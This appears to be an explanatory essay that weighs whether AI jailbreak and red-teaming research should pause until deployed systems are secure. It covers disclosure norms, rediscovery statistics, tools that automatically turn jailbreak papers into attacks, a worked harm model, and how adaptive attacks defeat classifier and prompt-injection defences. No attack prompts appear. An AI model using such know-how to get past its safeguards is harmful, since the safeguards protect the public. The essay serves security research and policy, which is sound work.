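# Should research on attacking AI systems wait until deployed systems are secure?

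## What attack research is and what pausing it could mean

Attack research on AI means deliberately finding or building ways to make an AI system break its own rules or safeguards. Companies that sell AI models do it to their own products. University groups, government institutes and people working alone do it too, often without being invited. Many of them publish what they find, and some people wonder whether they should hold off, at least until the systems the public already uses are secure. Specialists in ordinary software security argued over much the same question in 2000.

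A researcher who finds a way past the safeguards of a widely used model can keep working to learn how far the weakness reaches, tell the maker, or publish. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, point out that probing a model for harmful answers breaks developers' usage policies, so a researcher who keeps working may be breaking the rules. Publishing at once gives the method to anyone who wants it before the maker can respond. Telling the maker, which sounds safest, may not get a substantive response. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed screenshots of several very harmful answers to the address that the developer now called SpaceXAI gives for such reports, and received only an automated reply.

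### The vocabulary

A harmless hypothetical example can illustrate most of the terms. A bookshop puts an AI assistant on its website and forbids it to reveal how any novel ends.

A *safeguard* is anything meant to stop harmful use of a model. The bookshop might train its assistant not to tell customers who the murderer is, and might also check old conversations for leaks. Developers usually combine several safeguards. Anthropic protects its model Claude Fable 5 with safety training, access controls, monitoring after the fact, and classifiers. A *classifier* is a smaller AI system that reads requests and answers and blocks those it judges harmful; the bookshop's would block any reply that named the murderer. Classifiers make mistakes, and a developer can choose which kind it prefers. Anthropic set Fable 5's to block some requests that are probably innocent so that fewer dangerous ones get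 through.

A *jailbreak* is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. If some odd wording makes a bookshop's assistant reveal the ending of one detective story it was meant to keep secret, that wording is a jailbreak. If the same wording works for every novel in the shop, it is a *universal jailbreak*, one that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. Anthropic's draft scale for grading jailbreaks in cybersecurity scores how universal a jailbreak is. It also scores *uplift*, which is what an attacker can do with a technique beyond what other available means already allow. A jailbreak that reveals the end of *Hamlet* gives no uplift, because every library has the play.

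The same jailbreak can stop providing uplift once other tools can do what it enabled. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. It grades as severe a hypothetical jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw at that date, assuming no other tool could. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell today would score zero, because every security scanner now detects it.

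*Red-teaming* means attacking a system to find its flaws, usually with the developer's consent or for the developer's benefit. The bookshop does it by inviting a dozen regular customers to spend an evening trying to get the assistant to reveal endings. A 2023 White House executive order described AI red-teaming as a structured effort to find flaws, often in collaboration with developers. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, compared six such exercises and a large body of research and found no agreement on what red-teaming should cover, how to organise it or how to tell whether it had worked. Some red-teaming is paid work by invitation, such as Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, which offers up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak. Attack research is a wider term that also covers a stranger who attacks the bookshop's assistant without asking.

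An *open-weight model* is one whose files anyone can download and run, so its maker cannot recall or update every copy. If the bookshop had released its assistant this way, a customer could keep a leaky copy for good, even after the shop fixed its own. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) note in *From Firewalls to Frontiers* that developers cannot mitigate the flaws of such models after release. These models are also fifteen times easier to compromise than closed systems, according to Davies (2025) in *State of Jailbreaks*, which reports on tests at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body.

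People tend to confuse the last two terms, *dual use* and *information hazard*, which both describe knowledge. Knowledge or tools are *dual use* if they can be used both to protect and to harm. The bookshop's list of wordings that drew out endings is dual use because the shop can train a classifier on it and a prankster can use it to spoil novels. An *information hazard* is true information that can do harm simply by spreading. An accurate notice that "the assistant leaks the ending of this month's bestseller" is an information hazard because everybody who reads it learns where to look. The notice may also protect people by warning the shop, which would make it dual use too, but the term "information hazard" refers only to the harm.

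### Finding, building and publishing

Attack research includes finding a flaw, building tools that exploit it, and publishing the flaw or the tools. A person can do any of these without the others, and a rule against one need not restrict the others.

The distinction is an old one in software security. In ;login:'s *The Network Police Blotter* (2000), Marcus Ranum criticized full disclosure, the practice of publicly announcing a software flaw one has found, with details and sometimes a working tool. He objected to the announcements, but much more to the tools, which unskilled vandals could download and run. Some evidence supported treating the two differently. Rescorla's *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, a 2004 study of ordinary software, cites earlier work in which break-ins stayed relatively rare while attackers had only a description of a flaw and rose sharply once they had a tool.

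With AI systems, too, someone can build an attack tool without discovering a new attack. *Paper2Skill (2026)* turns jailbreak methods from public papers into reusable testing software, and warns that this may make known attacks easier to repeat in bulk.

Researchers who find an attack can also choose whether to publish all, part or none of it. *ADVERSA (2026)*, a study that got past the safeguards of models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, includes its results but not the exact prompts, which other researchers can request from the author. The author notified none of the three companies beforehand, reasoning that the general approaches were already well known. Companies make similar choices about their own tests. Feffer and colleagues examined six exercises, and specific examples of harmful behaviour were made public for only three. The full set of 38,961 attacks was published for one of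 these, and a selection for the other two.

Reporting an attack to the system's maker is also a separate act. It shares the knowledge without making it public, and most proposals for a pause would still allow it.

### Four versions of a pause

"Pause attack research until deployed systems are secure" can mean at least four things, which differ widely in whom they would restrict.

The most sweeping pause would be to *stop looking* for attacks at all. It would apply to everyone who deliberately attacks AI systems, including developers' own red teams unless the rule exempted them. It would end when somebody judged the deployed systems secure. But the usual evidence that a system is secure is that skilled people tried to break it and failed, so some attack research would have to resume before the pause could end.

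No named person or organisation is known to defend this version for AI. Usage policies that forbid customers to probe a model impose a similar rule, but they have no end date, and some of the developers that impose them also pay people to attack their models. The closest written case is Rescorla's, which concerns ordinary software. Rescorla used a public database of software flaws to test whether years of finding and fixing had depleted the supply. On the most favourable reading, half the flaws in a given release would still be undiscovered after about two and a half years, and the data were also consistent with no depletion at all. Rescorla advised developers to "somewhat deemphasize" the search and spend the effort on recovering from the flaws that do surface. This falls far short of a halt, and Rescorla expressly left room for research into new classes of flaw.

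The forum post *Is AI Gain-of-Function research a thing?* comes close to the idea but only asks whether there should be limits on the kinds of AI system that people use in safety tests. Its title borrows a term from biology, where gain-of-function research means giving a virus new abilities in order to study it. The security writer Bruce Schneier takes the opposite view. In *The Ethics of Vulnerability Research*, he asks whether looking for new software flaws is ethical and answers "Unequivocally, yes."

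A milder rule would let researchers keep attacking systems and reporting what they find to the makers, but bar them from publishing it. The rule would need the cooperation of conferences, journals and websites to have much force. Like a halt to the research itself, it would end once the deployed systems counted as secure.

No one is known to defend this version as a general rule for AI either. In software, Ranum defended it, begging anyone who found a flaw to work with the vendor and to stop handing out attack tools. Schneier's *Debating Full Disclosure* covers a later round of that debate, in which Ranum opposed disclosing flaws, Mark Miller of Microsoft argued for "responsible disclosure", and Schneier argued for publishing in full. The closest AI counterpart is another forum post, *Consider keeping your threat models private*, which recommends silence about risks that are new to public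 discussion, far from obvious or especially horrific. It hardly deals with jailbreaks, though. It is about descriptions of how AI could do harm, and it accepts that most discussion of this kind can probably stay public.

This version has few advocates, but some contracts already impose it. OpenAI and Anthropic both run programmes that pay for jailbreaks related to weapons of mass destruction, and both require participants to sign a confidentiality agreement. Under Anthropic's terms, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote them, participants need the company's consent to reveal even a jailbreak it has already fixed. These terms are stricter than a pause, because they continue to apply however secure the systems become.

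The rule to *publish only after a fix* creates a small, separate pause for each flaw. The finder keeps quiet until the developer has repaired the system. The rule binds the finder directly, but it also places at least a moral obligation on the developer, because the arrangement makes little sense if the developer never repairs the flaw. How long the finder must wait depends on whether the flaw is *patchable*, meaning that the developer can repair it so that exploitation stops. Sinha and colleagues observe that many of the best-known weaknesses of AI systems have no known fix. Applied strictly, the rule would keep such flaws unpublished indefinitely.

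For that reason, its defenders usually add a deadline. *Coordinated disclosure*, which has many supporters, means telling the developer privately first and publishing after an agreed or fixed delay. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a version in which researchers could describe their work in general terms once the developer has fixed the flaw or a set period has passed, while the full prompts and harmful answers stay confidential. They want an independent body to manage the process, modeled on the CERT Coordination Center, which has done this for software since 1988. Some AI developers follow the principle only for ordinary software flaws. Thinking Machines Lab's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* requires finders to keep quiet until they and the company have agreed on disclosure, but it excludes "model safety issues", which would normally include jailbreaks.

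The narrowest version is to *stop only the work that adds little*. It would apply to researchers choosing projects and, if it spread, to the reviewers and funders who judge the results. It is only loosely a pause, because it is a standing test for each project, with no end point and no link to the security of deployed systems. Rando defends it for AI in *Do not write that jailbreak paper*, a 2025 post for ICLR Blogposts that asks researchers to avoid new jailbreaks unless they have a very good reason. Rescorla's case leans the same way, since it was aimed mainly at routine reports of new examples of familiar flaws.

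### Pausing research and pausing deployment

All four versions restrict people who study AI systems, but none would stop a company from training a larger model or selling the one it has. Proposals to halt training or release would instead restrict developers, without stopping attackers.

The best-known proposal of that kind is the open letter of March 2023. Gaulkin (2023) reports in *What happened when WMD experts tried to make the GPT-4 AI do…* that hundreds of leaders from industry, policy and academia called for an immediate moratorium on developing AI more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that month. The letter was about building systems, so a researcher could have signed it and still continued attacking GPT-4.

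A more recent proposal would probably increase the need for attack research. The *AI Threat Prevention Act*, a draft law that the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning non-profit, published on 4 December 2026, would require independent safety testing before anyone uses or deploys AI systems that could, for example, enable cyberattacks or help build weapons. It would ban the most dangerous systems outright. Testers would struggle to check a system's safeguards without trying to get past them. Attack research can also lead to a halt in deployment. An alleged jailbreak led the US government to shut off access to Claude Fable 5 days after its launch, though Anthropic has since put the model back into service.

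## The dual-use argument for waiting

The usual reason for keeping a jailbreak quiet is that it is dual use. That alone settles nothing, because so is a great deal of useful knowledge. To conclude that researchers should wait, one needs four premises:

1. Publication gives attackers something they lacked.
2. The flaw stays open long enough for them to use it.
3. Defenders gain less from publication than attackers do.
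4. Restraint would hold: if researchers keep quiet, the information stays out of attackers' hands.

If all four premises are true of a jailbreak, publishing it makes people less secure, and the researcher should wait to publish until the developer has closed the flaw. If any premise is false, the argument fails for that jailbreak. The premises concern only publication, so they give no reason to stop looking for flaws unless information from the search leaks.

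Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, gave a general account of when publishing AI research helps attackers more than defenders. They tentatively concluded that publication would make security worse in "a significant fraction of cases". They wrote before today's kind of chatbot was on sale, and their examples are fake news articles and cloned voices. Their account still covers most of the issues jailbreaks raise, though it fits some better than others.

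### What attackers would have anyway

The obvious objection to the first premise is that attackers will find the flaw themselves or hear about it from each other. Shevlane and Dafoe call this *counterfactual possession*, meaning that the attacker would get the knowledge even if nobody published it. Software researchers have tried to measure how common it is, partly because governments that keep flaws secret for spying want to know whether their rivals have the same ones.

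*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a RAND Corporation study, used records of more than 200 zero-day exploits from 2002 to 2016. A zero-day exploit is an attack tool for a flaw that has no public fix. The flaws lasted 6.9 years on average before they became public, though a quarter lasted less than a year and a half and another quarter more than nine and a half years. Outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7% of any given stock of flaws within a year. According to Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate*, the risk over the first ninety days was under 1%. On these figures, keeping a software flaw secret for three months while the vendor repairs it carries little risk.

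RAND's figures don't match the experience of Logan Brown, who heads a company that sells zero-day exploits. In Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*, he says the average life in his experience was nearer one year. RAND counted flaws that became public, while the worry is that an adversary finds the same flaw and keeps it secret. Lawfare notes that this proxy may overstate the risk. It could also understate it, because if a spy agency found a flaw and used it carefully, its discovery would not appear in the data.

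In *Taking Stock* (2017), Herr, Schneier and Morris used a different method and got a higher figure. They counted how often two separate parties reported the same flaw, using more than 2,600 flaws in the Chrome and Firefox browsers, the Android operating system and the encryption library OpenSSL. The overall rate was 12.7%, with 10.8% for Chrome, 14% for Firefox and 21.9% for Android. For Chrome and Android, more than 60% of the repeat discoveries came within a month of the first disclosure. These figures are corrected from the first version of the study, which relied on Chrome's own labels for duplicates. Many of those duplicates were reports that Google's testing software had generated automatically, or several reports from one person. An earlier study by Andy Ozment, based on Microsoft's security bulletins from 2002 to 2004, had found a rate of just under 8%.

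The RAND and Herr figures measure different kinds of rediscovery. RAND's is a yearly rate for flaws that a single group kept secret, while Herr and colleagues' is a share of all the flaws reported in a handful of very popular products. The higher figure may reflect how many people were searching the same products at the same time. Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, went unnoticed for three years before two teams found it within days of each other. If having more people search makes rediscovery more likely, the figure for a famous chatbot could be well above any of these.

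None of these studies covers jailbreaks, but one recent test indicates how much time publication can save an attacker. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) attacked DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, for the research organisation FAR.AI. Using a jailbreak already posted on social media took them about 15 minutes. Two others that did not come from that post took 45 and 150 minutes and worked almost as well. The public jailbreak therefore saved between half an hour and a couple of hours, which is very little uplift. The testers were professionals, and a beginner might have needed longer, but for a model this poorly protected, the first premise is close to false. It is much more plausible for a model that takes skilled people weeks to break.

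The best reply to the objection is that publication helps some attackers more than others. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that it most helps people in a "Goldilocks zone", who are capable enough to use a piece of knowledge but not to discover it. They warn against judging a publication by its effect on the most capable attackers, such as hostile states, because it helps those attackers least.

Bilge and Dumitras (2013), in *Investigating Zero-Day Attacks*, found that attacks on ordinary software increased after the flaws behind them became public. They searched antivirus records from 11 million real computers for attacks that had begun before the flaw was disclosed, and identified 18 such flaws from 2008 to 2011. Attackers had exploited them in secret for 312 days on average, so some attackers did not need anyone to publish the flaws. But before disclosure, 15 of the 18 had each been used against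 fewer than 1,000 of the 11 million machines. Afterward, the volume of attacks grew by as much as 100,000 times. Some of that growth may be repackaged copies of the same malicious file, although Bilge and Dumitras doubt that this explains all of it. A more serious limit is that criminals had already judged all 18 flaws worth using. Most published flaws are probably less attractive to them, and attacks using those flaws would increase less.

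How far down the Goldilocks zone reaches depends on how hard the published work is to apply. Shevlane and Dafoe thought that a paper without code or tools would be of less use to unskilled attackers, but that it often prompts further work that lowers the barrier. For jailbreaks, AI has now done much of that further work. *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which AI agents read a jailbreak paper, write a program that carries out the attack, and check the program against the paper. The system rebuilt 30 published attacks, 8 of them from the text alone, in an average of 28 minutes each and with no human programming. The copies succeeded 0.26 percentage points more often than the originals on average, but overshoots and undershoots cancel out in that figure. The typical copy was 5.7 points off, and the differences ranged from 16 points below the original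 to 20 above.

The team also rebuilt five attacks twice, once with access to the original researchers' code and once without. The versions built with the code succeeded 86.3% of the time and the others 66.5%, compared with 77.0% in the original papers. Withholding code therefore hinders an automated reader, but in these five cases the text alone was enough to reproduce most of the reported success rate. The code added almost 49 percentage points for the most elaborate attack and about 5 for the simplest.

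*Paper2Skill*, the similar system described earlier, needs far less computation to convert a paper. Its developers converted 30 papers and compared six of the resulting attacks with the published results. The conversions averaged 72.65% and the originals 72.86%, but individual conversions scored from 34 points below the published result to 37.5 points above it, and the developers ran each only once. This is a poor result for a scientist who wants a faithful copy, but an attacker does not need fidelity and can try all six.

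Both systems affect the first premise by extending the Goldilocks zone to less skilled criminals. In 2020, most criminals might have been unable to misuse a technical paper because they could not follow it, but that protection is now weak.

### How long the flaw stays open

The second premise is about whether attackers can use a flaw before other people make and install the repair. If a developer repairs a flaw the afternoon it is announced, attackers get little from it, however widely the news spreads.

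Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, measured how attackers of ordinary software respond when a flaw is made public. They used records from 14 honeypots, decoy computers with no legitimate users, so any traffic reaching them is suspect. They followed 328 randomly chosen flaws through nine periods of about a week each between November 2002 and December 2003. Their simplest analysis compared how attacks on already-public flaws and on still-secret flaws changed from one period to the next. By that comparison, publication added 0.74 attacks per honeypot per day.

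This estimate is less reliable than it looks. Nearly all of it comes from three of the eight period-to-period comparisons, each with a standard error about as large as the effect, and only 44 of the 328 flaws drew any attacks. When the team instead followed each flaw through its own changes of status, it also found an increase, of 0.11 attacks a day.

In the simple comparison, a patch (a repair issued by the software vendor) cut attacks by 0.48 a day if the flaw was already public, but raised them by 0.25 a day if the flaw had been secret. In the second analysis, even patches for public flaws were associated with more attacks. Arora and colleagues' explanation is that a patch shows attackers where the flaw was, while many users are slow to install it. On average, the first attack came 16 days after publication when a patch accompanied the announcement, and 40 days after when none did. Publishing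 a software flaw only after a fix is available therefore also carries some risk. A company that runs an AI model on its own computers faces less of this risk, because it changes one system and no customer has to install anything.

Another study of ordinary software, *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, compared fully disclosed flaws with flaws disclosed in a limited way. Full disclosure brought the first attacks sooner and spread them across more targets, especially when defenders had many other flaws to deal with, but the total number of attacks was the same. On this evidence, publication mainly makes attacks happen sooner. That can still do damage, because fewer people have protected themselves in the early weeks.

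Attackers have become faster since then. The security firm DeepStrike has collected estimates by another firm, Mandiant, of the average gap between a flaw's disclosure and its first use in an attack. The gap was 32 days for 2021 and 2022 and five days for flaws disclosed in 2023. Mandiant's 2026 estimate is minus seven days, which means that attackers now typically exploit a flaw before a patch is released. These averages leave out the many flaws that nobody exploits. They show that attackers will use even a short window, which supports the second premise, but also that a growing share of attackers do not wait for disclosure, which weakens the first.

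Defenders of publication reasonably answer that publicity can shorten the window by embarrassing the vendor into acting. A 2005 study by Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang, as summarised by Arora and colleagues, found that vendors released patches earlier when disclosure came early. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* models the same idea mathematically. A planner acting for the public sets how long the vendor has before disclosure, and the vendor, knowing the deadline, decides how much effort to put into the patch. An early analysis of this kind, by Arora, Telang and Xu, found that neither secrecy nor instant disclosure was the best policy.

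Whether the pressure works depends on the AI developer. *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* reports that FAR.AI's findings led OpenAI and Google to make fixes to GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. DeepSeek's record is different. Fortune (2025) reported that in early 2025 researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania tried 50 common jailbreak prompts on its R1 model, and all 50 worked. In May 2026 Struppek and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V4-Pro refused every harmful request they made plainly. They then tried the jailbreak from social media, which had been written for an older model, DeepSeek-V3.2, and it worked every time without any changes. Their test shows that anyone could have reused the old jailbreak, but not how many people did.

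*Paper2Skill* reports the same contrast between developers. It tested 30 published attack methods on three models, using an automatic judge to decide which answers were harmful. The methods succeeded 90.6% of the time on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 31.3% on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 11.4% on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. All the methods had been available to all three companies through publication.

DeepSeek is the clearest case for the second premise, because a flaw that persists from one model to the next gives attackers plenty of time to exploit it. But the case also weakens the argument that researchers should wait. DeepSeek did not fix a publicly known flaw, and there is little reason to think it would have done so if told privately. V4-Pro is also open-weight, so no fix could reach every copy, and researchers who waited for one would wait indefinitely.

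### Who gains more

The third premise is the one Shevlane and Dafoe did most to develop. In their account, how much a publication helps attackers depends on how much it adds to what they would have known anyway and how well they can apply it. How much it helps defenders depends on the same two factors and three others: how many more people will work on a solution once they know of the problem, whether an effective solution exists, and how easily it can spread to everyone who needs it. Publication favours defence when a good fix exists and spreads easily. When there is no fix, or the fix is very expensive, defenders learn of a danger they can do little about.

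Ordinary software does well on this test. A patch often takes a few weeks to write, fixes the flaw completely and reaches most machines by automatic update. Attackers can also find a steady supply of flaws themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe accept that these facts make a reasonable case for publication, at least once the vendor has had time to prepare.

They then look at fields where the facts differ. In 2003 a researcher with a background in computer security published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key. He wrote that there was no simple and fully effective remedy short of giving up master keys. Someone would have had to replace the locks by hand, building by building, and locksmiths called him irresponsible. The imbalance between attack and defense is greater for nuclear weapons, because a uranium centrifuge design helps someone building a bomb but not someone building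 a shelter.

Shevlane and Dafoe doubt that AI resembles software closely enough for the disclosure norms of software security to apply to it. Their main reason is that AI misuse often exploits how people interact. In 2019 criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone, exploiting people's habit of recognising one another by voice, which no company can patch. Automatic detection of AI-made material might help, but attackers can train their systems to evade the detector. The researchers who built Grover, an AI system that wrote fake news articles, found that articles which slipped past its detector were harder to catch afterwards, unless the detector had many of them to learn from. Finally, the main defenders are often large technology companies with strong research staffs. These companies are the most likely to have discovered an insight without help, so they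 gain the least from its publication.

In 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a text-writing model, and at first declined to release it in full. Both sides of the resulting dispute used terms from software security. OpenAI called its caution "an experiment in responsible disclosure", and Richard Socher, the chief scientist of Salesforce, cited the same field when his company published a similar model immediately. Shevlane and Dafoe object that people who borrow these terms also import conclusions that may not fit AI. "Let users decide for themselves" is good advice when users can install a patch, but it helps much less when they are about to receive convincing fake phone calls.

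Jailbreaks fit this account only in part. The cloned voice exploited human trust, whereas a jailbreak exploits a company's product. If the company runs the model itself, it can change the safeguards for every customer at once. This makes a jailbreak more like a software flaw than like anything Shevlane and Dafoe worried about, so their pessimism does not automatically apply. But they also tell readers to check whether a weakness is "baked into the fundamentals of the system" or would yield to a superficial change. For many jailbreaks, the weakness seems more likely to be fundamental, in which case blocking one wording leaves it in place. How much publication helps defenders depends largely on which flaws a superficial change can fix.

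A critic can also object that the third premise counts too few defenders. A private report to one developer does not reach other developers whose models have the same weakness, academics who design safeguards, or a hospital that is deciding whether to buy the product. Shevlane and Dafoe include such people when they ask how many more will start to work on a solution, and the number could be large for a widespread weakness. Someone who favours waiting can answer that a researcher could also tell the other developers privately, but the academics and the hospital would still be left out.

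### Whether restraint would hold

After OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, two master's students at Brown University replicated it and published their version to show that a malicious actor could easily do the same and that holding back was futile. This objection to withholding applies more strongly to jailbreaks, since many of them take far less work than training a model. If a researcher withholds an attack, somebody else may publish it later anyway, and AI agents that search for attacks may shorten that delay.

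Shevlane and Dafoe reject the argument that researchers may as well publish because someone else would. If everyone reasons this way, everyone publishes, and the prediction comes true. They want researchers to ask instead, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" This is a good question for a conference that sets rules for its authors or for a funder choosing what to support, because their decisions apply to many people at once. It helps a lone researcher less, because one person's decision not to publish doesn't bind the rest of the field.

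Another difficulty with waiting is that academics are not the only people who publish attacks. The jailbreak that broke DeepSeek-V4-Pro came from social media, where nobody needs a reviewer's approval. Academic restraint would remove the papers that systems like *Jailbreak Foundry* use, but it would not stop posts like that one. It would therefore help most where academic work is well ahead of what hobbyists can do, and very little where the two are level.

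Still, silence can be useful even if it only delays an attacker. If the delay is half a year and the developer fixes the flaw in that time, the attacker finds it too late to use it. The fourth premise is better stated as a comparison between how long the secret lasts and how long the repair takes.

### A worked example

A hypothetical case shows how that comparison can favor either side. Suppose a firm runs an AI assistant that holds its customers' travel bookings, and a researcher finds a jailbreak that makes the assistant reveal them. Starting the month after attackers get the jailbreak, each month it remains unfixed causes 1 unit of harm.

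If the researcher publishes, attackers have the jailbreak straight away, but the publicity frightens the firm into a fix within 2 months. The harm is 2. If the researcher tells only the firm, the fix takes 6 months. Nothing bad happens in that time unless attackers find the jailbreak for themselves. Suppose there is a 5% chance each month that they do, provided they have not done so already. The chance that they hold it is then 5% by the end of the first month, 9.75% by the end of the second, and so on up to 22.6% by the end of the fifth. In general, if the monthly chance is *p*, the chance that they hold it after *k* months is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. Each of these chances is the expected harm in the month that follows, so the expected total is their sum:

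0.05 + 0.0975 + 0.143 + 0.185 + 0.226 = 0.70

Staying silent is much better. If the monthly chance is 40%, the same sum is 0.40 + 0.64 + 0.784 + 0.870 + 0.922 = 3.62, and publishing is better. The two choices are equally good at a monthly chance of about 17%.

If the flaw has no fix, publishing it leads to 24 units of harm over 24 months. Keeping it secret leads to an expected 9.84 units if attackers have a 5% chance each month of finding it themselves, and 21.50 if the chance is 40%.

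| Invented case | Publish at once | Private notice, 5% monthly chance of discovery | Private notice, 40% monthly chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix after 2 months if public, 6 if private | 2 | 0.70 | 3.62 |
| No fix within 24 months | 24 | 9.84 | 21.50 |

If the jailbreak is never fixed, staying silent is better in this model whatever the chance that attackers find it on their own, because publishing can only give it to them sooner. Publishing helps only by speeding up the repair. If the firm would have taken 3 months to fix the jailbreak after a private notice instead of 6, publishing would not have been better at any rate of discovery.

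The measured rediscovery rates for software flaws are far below the tipping point. RAND's 5.7% a year is roughly 0.5% a month, and at that rate the loss from six months of silence would be 0.07. Someone who defends publishing attacks on AI has to believe that jailbreaks are far easier to rediscover than the flaws in RAND's collection, or that developers do very little until somebody embarrasses them. Both beliefs are reasonable about some models. The times that Struppek and colleagues recorded on DeepSeek-V4-Pro suggest that rediscovering a jailbreak there could take an afternoon.

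The model assumes that one attacker who finds the jailbreak alone is as dangerous as everyone who reads a public paper. The 18 flaws Bilge and Dumitras studied suggest otherwise, since most of them affected few machines while they were secret. If a private discovery did a tenth of the harm of a public one, the harm from silence at 40% would fall from 3.62 to 0.36, and silence would again be the less harmful choice. The model also makes silence look better than it is by assuming that private notice leads to a fix. Barton-Cooper's report to SpaceXAI received an automated reply, and a researcher in that position has no fix to wait for. The model also leaves out what other developers learn from publication and how severe the harm is, although one jailbreak may reveal travel bookings while another helps somebody make a weapon.

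Its largest omission is the users, who can delete their accounts if they read that the assistant leaks their bookings. The harm then falls even though the flaw remains. In the case with no fix, publishing leads to less harm than silence at the 5% rate if the warning removes more than 59% of the harm from the start. This is roughly the reasoning behind FAR.AI's own policy, which is the opposite of the bottom row of the table. FAR.AI reports patchable flaws to developers and shares unpatched and unpatchable ones with the wider community, so that businesses and policymakers can decide what to do.

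A warning of that sort protects people only if they can avoid the harm, as the firm's customers can. When a jailbreak makes a model help with a cyberattack or a chemical weapon, the likely victims may never have used the model, and giving it up would not protect them. Governments and the companies that host the model could still act on the warning. But if the model is open-weight, the attacker can keep a private copy beyond their reach, which makes the 24 in the table much harder to reduce for such jailbreaks.

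## The argument that attacks lead to better defences

The main argument against a pause is that defenders learn from attacks. Nobody can trust a defence until somebody competent has tried to break it. Developers do not try hard enough to break their own systems, so outsiders have to help. Developers then turn the findings into improvements, which keep working after the attacks that prompted them have stopped. If all of this is true, a pause would delay the security its supporters want to wait for.

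Any of these steps can fail. The testers may be incompetent, the developer may leave a known flaw unfixed, as DeepSeek did, and a fix may last only until someone thinks of a new attack. Someone could also accept every step and still want researchers to keep their findings private.

### How an attack becomes a defence

Suppose a customer finds an odd wording that makes the bookshop's assistant reveal who the murderer is. Changing a few words would get around a block on that exact wording, so the staff have a language model write thousands of variations on the conversation, about other novels and in other languages, and label them as leaks. They also collect thousands of ordinary questions, such as whether a thriller would suit a twelve-year-old, and label those as harmless. Then they retrain the classifier on both sets and ask the customer to try again.

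Without the harmless questions, the classifier might block everything that mentions a plot. It gives each conversation a score and blocks the reply if the score reaches a threshold set by the shop. Even a low rate of wrongful refusals can mean many more refusals than leaks stopped, because harmless questions far outnumber attacks. Say the assistant gets 100,000 harmless questions a day and ten attempts to extract an ending. A classifier that catches all ten attempts and wrongly blocks 0.38% of the harmless questions will refuse 380 of them, or 38 for every leak it stops. At 0.05%, it will refuse 50.

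*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic did this for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The name comes from a "constitution", a plain-language list of what the model may and may not discuss. For example, it may explain school chemistry but not how to purify restricted chemicals. A model without safety training writes both permitted and forbidden questions and answers. Anthropic then has them translated, paraphrased and rewritten in the style of known jailbreaks. It also gives a model descriptions of known attack techniques and asks it to invent new ones.

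After training the classifiers on this data, the team tries many settings and keeps the one that catches the most jailbreaks within fixed limits on wrongful refusals. When someone reports a new kind of attack, the team can amend the constitution and generate many new examples.

### Why old attacks make a poor test

Having testers attack a system again each time its defences change is slow and expensive. It is much cheaper to save a list of old attacks and rerun them. The defence usually does very well on these because the developer has trained it on the same attacks or similar ones. But an attacker who fails with one approach will try another. To test for this, a tester needs an *adaptive attack*, which is designed against a particular defence by someone who knows how it works.

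Researchers learned this first with image recognition. By 2014 they had shown that small changes to a picture, which a person might not notice, could make a recognition system mislabel it. Researchers then proposed many defences, some at leading conferences. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) recounts how other researchers regularly broke these defences with variants of simple, well-known attacks. In 2017, for instance, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner bypassed ten methods of detecting altered pictures.

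A year later Carlini, Wagner and Anish Athalye explained why so many of the defences had looked sound. The standard attacks calculate a gradient, which measures how each small change to the picture affects the system's answer, and use it to find changes that cause a mistake. Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, summarise the finding that most of the proposed defences only made the gradient useless. The standard attacks then failed, but other methods could still find the mistakes.

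One method from this period had a measurable benefit. It generates new attacks against the model throughout training, so the model learns from attacks on its current weaknesses rather than from a stored collection. But it protects only against the kinds of attack included in training. The history of image defences is therefore very good evidence that untested defences should not be trusted, but much weaker evidence that attacks produce lasting improvements.

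Nasr and colleagues suspected that developers of language models were repeating the old mistake. Their team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 recent defences. Some were meant to stop jailbreaks and others prompt injection, in which a third party hides instructions in material that the model reads. Most of the inventors had reported that attacks almost never succeeded. When the team adapted its attacks to each defence, most of the 12 failed more than 90% of the time.

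The team also ran an online contest with over 500 participants, who broke every defence they faced. On a subset of the tests, one of the team's automated attacks succeeded 69% of the time, while the participants collectively succeeded 100% of the time. The comparison slightly favours the participants because it sets the best of several hundred people against a single program.

Most of the 12 defences were proposals from research papers, not the full set of safeguards around a commercial chatbot. Nasr and colleagues also used a lot of computing power, because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken at all, not how hard it would be for a criminal to break. They accept that filters can stop unsophisticated attackers. So an attack success rate above 90% should destroy confidence in the inventors' original tests, but it doesn't mean the defences were worthless.

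The inventors had tested their own defences, but their tests were too weak. This fits the claim that developers do not try hard enough, though some may have lacked good tools. Nasr and colleagues think the inventor of a defence is often best placed to find its weaknesses, and they urge inventors to attack their own defences by hand.

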